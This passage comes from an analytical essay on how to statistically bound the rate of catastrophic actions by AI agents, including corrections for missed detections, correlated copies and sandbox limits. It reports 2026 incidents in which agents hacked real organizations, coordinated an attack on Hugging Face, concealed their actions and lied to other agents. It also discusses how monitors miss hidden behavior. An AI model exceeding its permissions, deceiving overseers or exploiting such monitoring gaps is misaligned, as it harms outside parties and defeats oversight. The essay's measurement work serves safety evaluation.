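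The benchmark is harder to establish because human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo has to adjust for this and for the streets its cars use most. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. Zipper (2026) took a more sceptical view in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Given the evidence published since then, that claim seems right for deaths but hard to defend for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

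### From a tolerable number of events to clean hours

For agents, an analyst can derive the target from the planned deployment. Call the planned exposure T agent-hours, and suppose that the operator could tolerate m events over that period on average. The highest acceptable rate is then m/T. Dividing three by this rate gives the clean hours required:

clean hours = 3 × T/m

If a team plans to run agents for T hours and tolerates one expected event in that time, it needs to observe 3T incident-free hours before deployment. If it tolerates only one expected event in ten such deployments, it needs 30T.

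In the earlier example, the customer's 10,000 agents run for 1.68 million agent-hours in their first week. To put an upper bound of one on the expected number of catastrophic actions in that week, the laboratory would have needed about 5 million incident-free agent-hours, which would take its hundred agents nearly six years.

One expected event is a lenient standard for a catastrophe. At a rate of exactly one per T hours, the chance of at least one event during the deployment is 63%. The true rate may be well below this bound, and with a flat prior on the rate, the chance of at least one event during the deployment is 25% after 3T clean hours. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the chance of any event is at most 5% has to set m, the expected number of events, at 0.051, which requires about 58T clean hours.

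The required hours become very large at the scale at which AI companies now run agents. Anthropic (September 2026) reports 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. If they ran continuously, they would accumulate about 263 million agent-hours a year. To bound the expected number of catastrophic actions on this platform at one a year, Anthropic would first need about 788 million incident-free agent-hours, which would take the same 30,000 agents three years.

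The platform's load may well vary. If it averaged half as many agents, both totals would halve, but the test would still take three years at the same average load. Developers are also likely to replace the model several times in three years, which raises the question of whether hours from an old model count for a new one.

One catastrophe a year across a whole company is a rate of one per 263 million agent-hours, well inside the range that Butler and Finelli called ultrareliable. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, American drivers cause about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, which is about 70 times the target rate for the agents.

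This table gives the clean hours for a range of targets and the calendar time for three fleets that run without interruption.

| Rate to rule out | Clean agent-hours | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 agent-hours | 3,000 | 12.5 days | 3 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1 per 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 months | 30 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days | 10 hours |
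| 1 per million | 3 million | 34 years | 4 months | 4 days |
| 1 per 10 million | 30 million | 340 years | 3.4 years | 6 weeks |
| 1 per 100 million | 300 million | 3,400 years | 34 years | 14 months |
| 1 per billion | 3 billion | 34,000 years | 340 years | 11 years |

A research group with ten agents can rule out rates above one event per 10,000 agent-hours in a few months, but it could hardly rule out much lower rates by running them longer. A company with a thousand agents can rule out rates about a hundred times lower in the same time.

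These are minimum times because they assume that the agents pass. An agent whose true rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of finishing the required hours without an event. At a tenth of the target the chance is 74%, and at a hundredth it is 97%. Kalra and Paddock's requirement rose from 5 billion miles to 11 billion for the same reason. A team can plan for this by allowing one event in 4.74T hours, which raises the chance of passing to 92% for an agent at a tenth of the target. That may be reasonable when the event is an unwanted email, but a team probably wouldn't commit in advance to a test that allows one catastrophe.

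### What cars have and agents lack

Kalra and Paddock could take their benchmark from government statistics on road deaths and estimated distance driven. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how often people with the same access and tasks as an AI agent cause a disaster per hour of work.

A company might try to estimate a human benchmark from its own history. Suppose it employs 5,000 system administrators who each work 1,800 hours a year, and that two of them have destroyed irreplaceable data in the past ten years. This gives one catastrophe per 45 million hours, but with only two events, the 95% interval runs from about one per 12 million hours to one per 370 million. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and acknowledged that allowing for uncertainty in it would increase the required mileage. For the administrators, the choice of benchmark within this interval could change the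 required hours by a factor of thirty.

The mile is also a better unit than the agent-hour. Miles differ, but a mile is the same distance at any speed, whereas agents can do very different amounts of work in an hour. Suppose an agent takes one step every ten seconds. A target of one event per 263 million hours is then one per 95 billion steps. A version that works four times as fast would complete four times as many tasks an hour. If the danger comes from the tasks, its hourly rate of dangerous events would also be four times as high, even though it would be no more dangerous on any one task. A developer could also halve the hourly rate by letting its agents sit idle half the time.

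Different counting rules can distort comparisons even for cars. Waymo points out that American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing one company's crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make the company look almost twice as bad as it was. Agents have no agreed counting rules, so a required number of agent-hours means little unless the analyst also describes what the agents do in an hour.

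The most important difference may be the size of the harm. A car crash usually kills a few people at most, so a bound on the rate of fatal crashes also roughly bounds the number of deaths. An agent with access to payments, infrastructure or thousands of other computers has no such natural limit on the harm it can cause in one incident.

In a made-up case, 99 of every 100 catastrophic actions cost $1 million each and the remaining one costs $10 billion. The average cost is about $101 million, nearly all of it from the $10 billion action. An operator who had bounded catastrophic actions at one a year would still know little about its expected losses, because a record with no incidents contains no data on how costs are distributed. To show directly that the 30,000-agent platform would produce a $10 billion action no more than once a century, the operator would need about 79 billion clean agent-hours.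 The tolerable number of events therefore has to depend on how bad the worst of them could be, and estimates of that for agents are mostly guesswork.

### Cheap hours and parallel copies

A developer might reply that agent-hours are much easier to accumulate than miles. Each test car needs a chassis, a road and, in the early years, a trained operator. With enough computing power, a developer can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes, so Butler and Finelli's limit of ten copies doesn't apply. The copies can also do useful work that helps pay for the test.

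This is a good reply for moderate rates. With 30,000 agents, six weeks of clean running would rule out rates above one event per 10 million agent-hours, which is where Butler and Finelli's ultrareliable range begins. A large AI company could therefore show much more by direct testing than an aircraft manufacturer could in 1993, if its hours counted in full. The advantage runs out at lower rates, because ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many agent-hours. If an agent-hour cost one dollar, the test for the 30,000-agent platform would cost $788 million.

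Someone or something also has to check the results. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether a program's output is correct often takes longer than producing it. At one minute per agent-hour, reviewing the logs of 788 million agent-hours would occupy about 6,600 people for a year. In practice developers would use automated monitors, and the bound would then depend on how many events the monitors missed.

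Running agents in parallel can also miss behavior that takes time to develop. In the table, 30,000 agents can rule out a rate of one event per 1,000 agent-hours in six minutes, but this assumes that every agent-hour carries the same risk. An agent that becomes dangerous only on its third day will look safe in a six-minute test, however many copies are running. Only the hours that agents run from their third day onward count toward bounding the rate of this behavior.

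Developers can sometimes also shorten testing by running a system faster than it would run in use. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to reach the first expected failure at their strictest target. It would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, but more than a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. Tests of an agent in a simulated office might be sped up in the same way, but an agent that negotiates with real people by email has to wait for their replies.

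The test itself can also cause harm, and cheaper computing does not reduce that risk. A test long enough to rule out a rate at 95% confidence will produce three events on average if the agents have that rate. Stopping at the first event would limit the damage, but an agent right at the limit would still have a 95% chance of causing one before the test ended. If the agents have live access to the internet and the event is a catastrophic action, the test would harm real people. Running 30,000 copies in parallel would make the harm happen sooner, not make it less likely.

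## Deciding what counts as an event and whether it would be noticed

The calculations so far took the number of events as given. In practice, someone has to define which logged actions count as events, and the resulting bound holds only for that definition.

A test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026 gives very different bounds under two reasonable definitions of an event. AISI gave agents built on seven different models a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

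If an event is an unsanctioned action against outsiders, the observed rate is 8.2% of runs and the upper bound is 13.5%. If only irreversible harm to outsiders counts, the same 122 runs contain no events and the upper bound is 2.4%. Both calculations treat the runs as independent. Someone could truthfully quote the first result to alarm the public or the second to reassure it.

Both bounds also average over seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted, over 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined, so they had no events under either definition, but 44 runs are only enough to put an upper bound of 6.6% on their pooled rate.

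AISI adds that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from one agent's sustained activity. The formulas for an hourly rate assume independent events, so an analyst should count a connected sequence of actions once. Counting runs with at least one event has a similar effect.

### Settling the hard cases in advance

Developers sometimes judge an incident by its cause. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that after Gemini entered the companies' systems during a test, Google said that the model had caused no harm and that it did not consider the behavior misalignment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's own cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Both judgments may be fair, and causes matter for preventing a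 repeat, but a definition of an event that depends on cause lets a developer explain an incident away after it has happened. A safer definition refers to what the agent did, to whom, and whether the owner had given permission.

Even then, some cases are hard to classify. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for unauthorized access to Australian government websites. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists the four services involved. A model gained access to non-public files at one of them, which publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. At another, attempts to get past access controls failed. At a third, OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. An analyst could reasonably count one, two or three events. Someone counting only irreversible harm might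 count none, since Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare case "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The severity of an event can also change as people investigate it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first email to the Australian agency, sent on September 10, which reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's September 28 statement included credentials among the things the model retrieved. Analysts should therefore report a bound with the date on which they classified the events.

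For the laboratory in the earlier examples, a usable definition might be: "An agent deletes, alters, copies or transfers data or money belonging to someone outside the laboratory, without the owner's permission, and nobody can restore the earlier state within 24 hours." Copying private data would always qualify, since nobody can reliably undo it. The laboratory could count failed attempts separately, because they show what the agent tends to do even when luck prevents the harm. It should count unclear cases as events, which can only make the bound more cautious.

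The analyst then has to apply the definition to the whole record. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes one way to do this for coding agents that overstate how complete or well checked their work is, or that weaken oversight of it. A language model uses a written rubric to mark whether each transcript contains the behavior. Because the model reads every transcript in the dataset, this method can measure how often the behavior occurs there.

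### Why a catalogue of incidents gives no rate

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, publishes a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The June 2026 copy lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). *Deception* covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence.

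The overreach and deception scales each have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher tiers involve subverting routine security or monitoring, and the highest involve resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. A language model then scores each incident within its tier, rating overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a human and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

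An analyst could use these scales to define an event, for example as anything above the lowest tier of overreach, but neither scale measures harm. An agent that cheats on a test and lies about it can score high on deception without hurting anyone. The catalogue also covers only deliberate acts, so it excludes an agent that destroys a hospital's records by mistake. A definition of catastrophic actions has to include such accidents, so it needs a separate measure of how severe and how reversible the harm is.

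The catalogue also can't be used to calculate a rate, because it doesn't record how many agent-hours the 44 incidents came from. Even the count is hard to interpret because of how METR collected the incidents. Eighteen came from its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting ones. Companies supplied two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more incidents in the catalogue because it published more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's.

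METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. It first collected the reported incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which says that participating companies could withdraw silently and redact non-public information about themselves.

This selection affects one of the catalogue's more reassuring findings. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. That may well be true of these cases, but an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would have been much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

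### Correcting the bound for missed events

A clean record can miss events in the same way. The chance that an event would appear in the record if it occurred is the *detection probability*, s. If events occur at some true rate, recorded events occur at s times that rate. A clean record of T agent-hours puts an upper bound of 3/T on the rate of recorded events, so:

s × rate = 3/T, so rate = 3/(sT)

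Missing events has the same effect as running the agents for less time. The laboratory's 16,800 agent-hours count as 13,440 if the detection probability is 0.8, and as 1,680 if it is 0.1.

| Detection probability | Upper bound after the laboratory's clean week | At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 agents would produce one event every | Clean weeks needed for the original bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one per 5,600 agent-hours | 34 minutes | 1 |
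| 0.8 | one per 4,500 | 27 minutes | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | one per 560 | 3.4 minutes | 10 |

Lowering the detection probability from 1 to 0.8 raises the laboratory's bound by 25%, which most analysts could accept. At 0.1, the laboratory would need ten weeks without a recorded event to establish the bound it thought it had established in one. The same correction applies to the larger multipliers used when the record contains events, so one recorded event gives a bound of 4.74/(sT).

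Detection probability is rarely known, but a team can estimate it by planting staged events in the logs and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 16 out of 20, the estimate is 0.8, but with so few trials, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.6. Using 0.6 gives the laboratory a bound of one event per 3,400 agent-hours. The detection probability and the bound now each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined result has only 90% confidence. Allowing each a 2.5% chance restores 95% confidence and raises the bound to one event per 2,600 agent-hours, more than twice the original. Even finding all 20 staged events would only support a detection probability of at least 0.86.

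The correction assumes that every event has the same chance of being noticed, independently of the others, but this is often untrue. A monitor might catch every unauthorized payment and miss every leaked password. If four out of five events are payments, its average detection probability is 0.8, but the record gives no information about leaked passwords, however many hours it covers. Analysts should therefore estimate detection separately for each kind of event, and should not claim a bound for any kind their monitoring cannot detect.

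### Why the worst events may be the easiest to miss

Some severe events are hard to miss. If an agent wipes a customer's database, the customer will probably report it. Other severe events may be much less likely to be detected than mild misbehavior.

Dangerous behavior can be harder to notice than an ordinary mistake, such as a clumsy email, because an agent that deliberately does something forbidden may also misreport it. The top of METR's deception scale is defined as behavior that takes an active investigation to uncover. METR found that companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Staged events are a poor guide to how often a team would notice concealed behavior, because people tend to stage what they already know how to recognize. For example, a team that finds 80% of its staged events might find 10% of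 the ones an agent has tried to hide.

Harm can also occur outside the laboratory, where its reviewers don't look. The reviewers then depend on victims to notice the harm, and victims may not. When Anthropic tried to contact three organizations whose systems its models had entered, the two it reached had not detected anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the Medicare breach.

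An outsider who relies on public disclosures is less likely than the developer to learn of an event, because the developer may not publish what it finds. Suppose a developer notices 80% of events and discloses half of those. The developer's bound is 3/(0.8T), but the outsider's detection probability is only 0.4, so the outsider's bound is 3/(0.4T), twice as high.

### Incidents that came to light months later

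Three cases from 2026 show how long an apparently clean record can last after an event has occurred.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations | from April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies | May | late July | September 18 |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19, Australian time | by August 12 | September 24 |

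Anthropic took between 12 and 16 weeks to discover the earliest of its incidents. The transcripts had contained the evidence all along, but Anthropic did not begin looking until July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had identified all three incidents.

In the Gemini case, Google learned of the incidents about two to three months after the test. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed them after the Wall Street Journal published a story.

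OpenAI documented the Medicare incident within 54 days. It emailed the responsible agency another 29 days later, and staff there first read the email the following afternoon, according to documents that Information Age describes.

By June 30, 2026, agents had entered the systems of at least five organizations in these cases: three in the Gemini test, the Medicare portal, and at least one of Anthropic's three. On that date, none of the agents' developers knew. An analyst who asked all three companies that day about such incidents would have heard of none of these, even if everyone had answered honestly. METR's catalogue of 44 incidents, as it stood in June, could not have included them either.

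Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. If someone had treated those runs as incident-free before the review, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of one affected run in 47,000. The review found six affected runs, or one in 23,500, which is twice that bound. With six events, 11.84 replaces the 3 in the rule of three, and the upper bound rises to one run in 11,900. Even this bound is rough, because four of the six runs affected the same organization and were probably not independent.

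Known delays probably understate the problem, because an incident that takes two years to surface can't yet appear in a list from 2026. The probability of detection therefore depends on when the analyst stops counting incidents. Suppose the laboratory would notice 10% of serious events by the end of its week and 80% within six months, after a thorough review of the logs and time for outsiders to complain. If it has still found none by then, its bound improves from one event per 560 agent-hours to one per 4,500 without any more agent-hours. Rereading old logs may be the easiest way for many teams to improve their bounds. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior that may have gone unnoticed.

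The delay can also be short. In AISI's July test, the unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28, and its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. The alert came from general security monitoring, but AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees this lack of live monitoring as the common failure in the year's incidents, saying in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring."

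### When overseers stop an agent

The more closely people monitor agents, the more often they will stop one before it does any harm. They should, but the record then reflects both the agent and its overseers. AISI terminated all its runs within an hour of the alert, so nobody knows what the agents would have done next. It also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Those 122 runs caused no harm partly because of AISI's security team and the strangers who were suspicious of the agents' code.

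An analyst who wants a bound for the agent alone should count each run only up to the first intervention, because after that a person has changed the agent's course. Similarly, if an agent has to ask permission before every payment, its record cannot show how it would handle money unsupervised.

Suppose overseers stop four of the hundred agents after 40 hours each during the laboratory's week, because each seems about to delete a customer's files. The other 96 finish without an event. The exposure falls from 16,800 to 16,288 agent-hours, and the bound rises only slightly, from one event per 5,600 agent-hours to one per 5,400.

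That bound is too optimistic, because the overseers stopped the four agents when an event seemed most likely, so leaving out the later hours removes the most dangerous part of the record. A more cautious approach treats all four interventions as events. The multiplier for four events is 9.15, which gives a bound of one per 1,800 agent-hours. This could overstate the danger, since some of the agents might have stopped by themselves. Unless the laboratory can let similar agents continue in a sealed copy of the environment and see what they do, it should report both bounds and describe the four interventions.

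The bound for agents and overseers together is also valid and may be the one a customer needs, but it applies only if the customer supervises the agents as well as the laboratory did. If the laboratory always had one overseer for every ten agents, a customer running 10,000 agents would need a thousand overseers on duty at all times. A customer who plans to have only twenty should use the bound for the agent alone.

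## Counting hours that are independent and relevant

Even with a clear definition of the event and good monitoring, 3/T can be far too low, because it counts every agent-hour as an independent and equal chance for the event to occur. An hour adds little evidence if the agent is only repeating what it or another copy has already done, and none if the event could not have happened during that hour.

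### Choosing a unit

An analyst can count the same record in hours, actions, tasks, runs or whole experiments. The best unit is usually the smallest one in which the dangerous behavior has a new chance to occur, so that a safe result in one unit does not determine the result in the next. Suppose each of the laboratory's hundred agents takes one action every ten seconds and finishes 20 tasks during the week.

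| Unit | Number in the clean week | 95% upper bound | Suits dangers that come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 6 million | one event per 2 million actions | slips in single commands, such as deleting the wrong folder |
| Hour | 16,800 | one per 5,600 hours | things that reach the agent at a steady pace, such as emails from strangers |
| Task | 2,000 | one per 670 tasks | the assignment itself, such as a task with no honest solution |
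| Run | 100 | 2.95% of runs | whatever builds up in one agent's memory |
| Whole experiment | 1 | 95% of experiments | agents influencing one another, or a set-up they all share |

If the customer's 10,000 agents work as the laboratory's did, the bounds per action, hour, task and run all allow about 300 events in the first week. If the customer gives each agent 60 tasks a week instead of 20, the bound per task allows about 900 events, while the bound per hour still allows about 300. The larger figure is right if the danger comes from the tasks.

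Agent-safety evaluations have no standard unit for counting. Bouke audited 102 published evaluations and found 17 different units, ranging from a single tool call to a minute of clock time.

### Why copies of an agent overlap

Field experiments often run several agents on the same model and let them share files or a group chat. If a web page with hidden instructions would trick one of the laboratory's agents into sending out passwords, it would probably trick the others too. If none of the hundred agents came across such a page that week, their incident-free hours provide very little evidence about that danger.

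Shared memory and shared chats also make agent-hours less independent. An agent that writes "we have permission to use the finance account" in a shared notebook may change what every other agent does next. Caution can spread in the same way, so a week without incidents may reflect one sensible message early on.

Sharing a model matters less if the analyst only wants to know about that model, because its tendencies are what the experiment measures. Two copies that work on unrelated tasks in separate environments may give nearly independent evidence about those tendencies. The remaining dependence comes from whatever the copies encounter or read in common.

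Survey statisticians have a correction for this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes it from Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters. The correction needs the *intraclass correlation*, r, which is the share of all the variation that lies between clusters and not within them. At r = 0, agents in the same cluster are no more alike than agents in different ones. At r = 1, they all do the same thing. For a cluster of m agents:

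design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing m by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent agents that would provide the same amount of information. For 27 agents at r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 26 × 0.5 = 14, so the effective sample size is 27/14, or about 1.9.

Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the number of correlated observations needed to match n independent ones as n(1 − r)/(1 − nr). At r = 0.1, matching five independent agents takes nine correlated ones and matching nine takes 81, but no number of correlated agents can match ten.

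The ceiling applies to each cluster separately, so many small clusters are better than a few large ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the formula this way to repeated trials of the same tasks. At r = 0.5, a hundred agents in one shared chat count as two independent agents, while the same hundred in ten separate chats of ten count as 18, provided nothing important connects the chats.

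For the laboratory's clean week, the bound changes with r as follows.

| Correlation between agents | Independent agents they are worth | Effective agent-hours | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16,800 | one per 5,600 agent-hours |
| 0.01 | 50 | 8,440 | one per 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 1,540 | one per 510 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 330 | one per 110 |
| 1 | 1 | 168 | one per 56 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice, yet it would halve the laboratory's effective exposure. The loss is much greater for larger fleets. At the same correlation, the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform would provide only as much exposure as about 100 independent agents, and the three-year test calculated earlier would take about 900 years.

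### Assuming a correlation that the record cannot show

The laboratory cannot estimate r from its own clean record, because estimating a correlation requires some agents that had an event and some that did not. A hundred independently safe agents and a hundred copies that would all fail together can produce identical logs. The analyst therefore has to assume a value for r, and should show the bound for several values.

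Common behaviors offer some guidance on r. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes how to run an agent repeatedly on the same tasks and separate the variation between tasks from the variation between repeats. An analyst could use this method to measure r for a frequent behavior, such as failing a task.

Researchers have found high correlations for language models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark. Ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and ten more ratings from the least correlated model raised its figure only to 1.89. Mixing models may not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges from seven model families overlapped so much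 that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges.

These results concern repeated judgments of the same item, where overlap should be greatest, so they probably overstate r for agents on different tasks. They are also little help in estimating r for a rare event, which depends on what would trigger the event. An r of 0.5 seems a reasonable pessimistic assumption for agents that share a chat or a memory. For separate agents on unrelated tasks, 0.01 may be closer, but that is a guess.

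The design effect is also only approximate for clean records. Kish's formula describes the uncertainty of an average, but the chance of a clean record depends on how the agents' outcomes come to be correlated. For the 27 agents, an effective sample size of 1.9 gives a 95% upper bound of 79% on the chance that an agent has an event during its run. If all the agents share a single outcome half the time and are independent otherwise, r is still 0.5, but the exact bound is 90%. If they share a level of risk that varies smoothly between experiments (a beta-binomial model), the bound is 64%. Ignoring the correlation gives 10.5%, which is far too low in every case.

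### When a whole run is one draw

The hours within a single run can also depend on one another. In the extreme case, something fixed at the start, such as the wording of the agent's instructions, determines whether the run will go wrong. A thousand hours of that run then count as only one independent observation. If the run is clean, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a bad start is 95%. Two clean runs lower the bound to 78%, ten lower it to 26%, and 59 lower it to just below 5%.

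The thousand hours still bound the rate of any danger that arises independently in each hour of the run. They are also decent evidence that this agent will run without an incident tomorrow, but not that the next agent will.

For example, Emergence AI used Emergence World, the research platform described at the start, to run five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, although the agents had tools for all three. The company recorded no crimes in the town that used only Claude Sonnet 4.6.

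Ten agents running for 15 days make 3,600 agent-hours, so the rule of three would put the upper bound at one crime per 1,200 agent-hours. If the town counts as a single run instead, the upper bound on the chance that such a town has any crime is 95%. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) calls Claude "the safest" in its headline, but the company makes no statistical claims about how the models rank.

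Several findings suggest that the hours in a town were far from independent. According to Emergence AI, the course of each town was essentially fixed within the first week. In the mixed town, two of the ten agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown. An agent's neighbors may also have affected its behavior, since one of the two Claude agents in that town committed three crimes, while Claude agents living only with each other committed none.

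But the 95% bound is probably too pessimistic. Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the towns kept the same general character, although the numbers varied. It published figures from only one representative run of each. If there were five Claude towns and none had any crime, the bound would fall to 45%. Outsiders would therefore learn more from crime counts for every run than from another month of the same town.

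The study is also a company's evaluation of its own platform. Its definition of crime covers successful punches, thefts and arson, but not lies. Emergence AI checked the agents' claims against their account balances and confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude town, which had no recorded crimes. That is one deception per 200 agent-hours, and in nearly all of them an agent pretended to have run out of credits.

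### One attack or seven hundred

Dependence matters just as much when events do occur. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist later estimated, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

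Suppose the launch had 30,000 agents. If each of the 700 participants counts as an event, the rate is 2.3% of agents, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to 2.5%. If the whole attack counts as one event, there was one event in one launch, and the rate of attacks per launch could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, using a one-sided 95% lower bound.

The 2.3% is the share of these agents that took part, which an investigator needs to judge the scale of the incident. Someone planning another launch needs to estimate how likely it is to lead to an attack, and the whole incident counts as one event in that estimate.

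Applying the 2.3% to future launches would be a mistake because these agents did not join the attack independently. They organized on a shared board, and about 95% of those involved ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was growing, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. If agents did join independently at a 2.3% rate, a launch of 50 agents would include at least one attacker 69% of the time.

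The number of events also depends on how the analyst separates episodes. OpenAI describes agents leaving messages for one another and gaining unauthorized internet access in May, then taking control of an internal software server between June 26 and July 4. The Hugging Face attack followed between July 11 and July 13. An analyst would record one event if counting intrusions into Hugging Face's production systems, but at least three if counting episodes in which agents broke through the limits of their environment. Those three would not be independent, because OpenAI had trained the agents that started the July message board while an earlier board existed.

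If all 30,000 agents had behaved well, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of one attacker per 10,000 agents. But the launch would still have counted as only one trial without an attack, so the upper bound on the risk that a launch leads to an attack would have been 95%.

### Hours in which nothing could have happened

Independent hours count only if the event could have occurred during them. Suppose the event is wiping a customer's database, and the laboratory's agents could write to databases for only two hours a day. The exposure then falls from 16,800 agent-hours to 1,400, and the upper bound is one event per 470 hours *with access*. If a customer gives agents access around the clock, that bound applies to every hour.

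Emergence World is a clearer example because its agents could die. Two of its towns each had about one crime every five agent-hours, although one had nearly four times as many crimes in total. Emergence AI counted 683 crimes in the town that used Gemini 3 Flash and 183 in the town that used Grok 4.1 Fast. Everyone in Grok's town was dead after about four days, so that town had at most 960 agent-hours of exposure.

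Lack of opportunity can be harder to spot when agents try something and the environment stops them. Bouke offers a way to separate trying from succeeding, treating a run as a series of up to K attempts at a task. The run can end when the agent completes the task, when it stops safely (by reporting that the task is impossible or by asking a human), or when it escapes, meaning that one of its actions has an effect outside the limits its operator set. A monitor may also end the run. Bouke calls this a competing-hazards model because whichever ending happens first prevents the others.

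A *hazard* is the chance that a particular ending occurs at a given attempt if the run has lasted that long. The escape hazard, e, is the product of two probabilities:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits on that attempt, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In a perfectly sealed environment, b is zero, so the record will contain no escapes however often agents try.

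Suppose a team observes 10,000 attempts without an escape, so the upper bound on e is 0.03%. If the environment blocks 99% of forbidden actions, b is 0.01 and a could be as high as 3%. In a deployment that blocks only half of them, the same agent would have an escape hazard of up to 1.5% per attempt, fifty times the bound from the test. This assumes that the agent would try forbidden actions equally often in both environments. Bouke warns that it might not, because what an agent attempts depends on what its environment offers and on whether earlier attempts failed.

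In two of the evaluations that Bouke examined, models attempted prohibited actions at least twice as often as they succeeded. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, 23 of 25 runs included a prohibited attempt, but only three succeeded. Counting only successes would put the rate in the second evaluation at 12% instead of 92%.

A third evaluation found no unauthorized tool calls in 840 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.36% on the rate per run. In Bouke's interpretation, the test software blocked the prohibited tools, so no violation could have appeared whatever the agents were inclined to do. The agents also probed the rules more often at maximum reasoning effort, a warning sign missing from the headline result.

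### How the risk accumulates over attempts

To find the chance that a run escapes by attempt K, Bouke adds up the chance of an escape at each attempt, multiplied by the chance that the run has lasted that long. If h is the total chance that the run ends at a given attempt, in any way, then:

F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 − h₁) + e₃(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + … , up to attempt K

This is the *cumulative incidence* of escape. If the hazards stay the same at every attempt, it simplifies to:

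F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

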